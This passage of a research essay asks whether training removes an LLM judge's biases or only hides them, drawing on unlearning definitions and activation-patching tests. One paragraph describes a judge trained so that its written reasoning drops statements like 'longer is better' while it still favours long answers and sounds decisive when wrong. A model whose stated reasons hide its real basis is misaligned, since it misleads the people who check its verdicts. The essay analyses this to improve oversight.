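The losses help explain this. DPO, the unlikelihood loss and GRPO all depend on the probabilities the model gives to text, so two networks that give the same probabilities on the training examples have the same loss, even if one has lost the bad habit and the other only avoids triggering it. Training starts from a network that has the habit and usually takes small steps, so the network will probably learn to avoid triggering the habit before training removes any of it. Lee and colleagues suspect that the pressure to stay close to the reference model makes this more likely.

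### Unlearning and the standard for removal

Research on machine unlearning has a stricter definition of "gone". Its goal is to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data, such as private records. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes exact unlearning, where the result is indistinguishable from a model retrained without the data, from approximate unlearning, which allows a bounded difference. If U is the unlearned model and R the retrained one, the usual approximate guarantee is that for every set S of possible models

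P(U ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(R ∈ S) + δ

and the same with U and R exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero, the two models have the same distribution.

Exact unlearning takes too much compute for large language models, and without a retrained model to compare with, it is hard to verify that an approximate method has worked. The survey therefore distinguishes between truly deleting knowledge and suppressing it in the model's behaviour. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" for language models.

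DPO is one of the methods researchers use for unlearning, so the comparison with judges is fairly direct. The developer pairs a refusal, as the preferred response, with the answer the model is supposed to forget, as the rejected one. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) points out that this changes which output the model prefers and doesn't directly remove the parameters associated with the fact. That describes the training objective, not what remains in the network. Activation patching can measure what remains, and *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) applies it to this question.

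Even the definition of unlearning is hard to apply to a judge. Unlearning starts with a known set of data to forget, so somebody could in principle train R, the retrained model that serves as the standard. No particular set of documents taught a judge to overlook subtraction errors or favor bullet points, so there is no R to compare it with, and a developer has to look for the habit itself.

### From toxicity to reasoning errors

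The evidence from toxicity should apply best to a judge's simplest habits. A preference for longer answers, for the first answer or for a tidy layout could well correspond to a single direction in the hidden embeddings, as toxicity roughly does. DPO might then teach the judge to offset that direction on inputs like its training data, and the preference could reappear on inputs where the offset is too small.

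Judges make many kinds of reasoning error. A judge may copy a number wrongly, attribute a mistake to the wrong answer, forget a length limit or praise a heading that repeats the instructions. These errors probably have different causes inside the network, so bypassing one would do little about the others. Some errors come from a missing step, which leaves no behaviour to suppress. When Con-J overlooked the 1,400 metres in the soldiers' problem, it hadn't done the subtraction or hadn't used the result, and erasing a habit wouldn't have made it do so.

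Removing every trace of the habit from the network would sometimes be harmful, too. A judge has to follow a bad argument to find its flaw, and it has to detect that an answer is neatly laid out if the user asked for a neat layout. The reasonable goal is to stop neatness from affecting the verdict when it is irrelevant, while leaving the network able to detect it. Finding neatness in a trained judge's hidden embeddings would therefore do little to show that the habit remains. A researcher would also have to show that neatness still influences the verdict when it is irrelevant.

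Penalising a judge's written reasoning can remove statements such as "Answer 1 is better because it is longer" while the judge still favours longer answers. It may also remove a useful sign that a verdict could be wrong. When GPT-4o rated Con-J's maths rationales as unclear about which answer was better, or as conflicting with the verdict, the verdict was right only 59.9% of the time, compared with 85.0% overall. Ye and colleagues suggest that such rationales could show which verdicts a person should check. A judge that learned to sound decisive in those cases would be no more accurate, and its mistakes would be harder to spot.

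The methods used for toxicity could test a judge directly. A researcher could take the earlier version of the soldiers' problem, with 700 laid out neatly and 475 clumsily, and add a second version with the layouts swapped. Suppose the judge picks the neat answer in both versions before training and 475 in both afterwards. Activation patching could identify the neurons through which layout affected the original judge's verdict. The researcher could then increase the influence of those neurons in the trained judge. If it went back to choosing 700 when that answer was neat, training had only bypassed the habit. If it kept choosing 475, the habit might be gone, or it might now depend on neurons the researcher hadn't identified.
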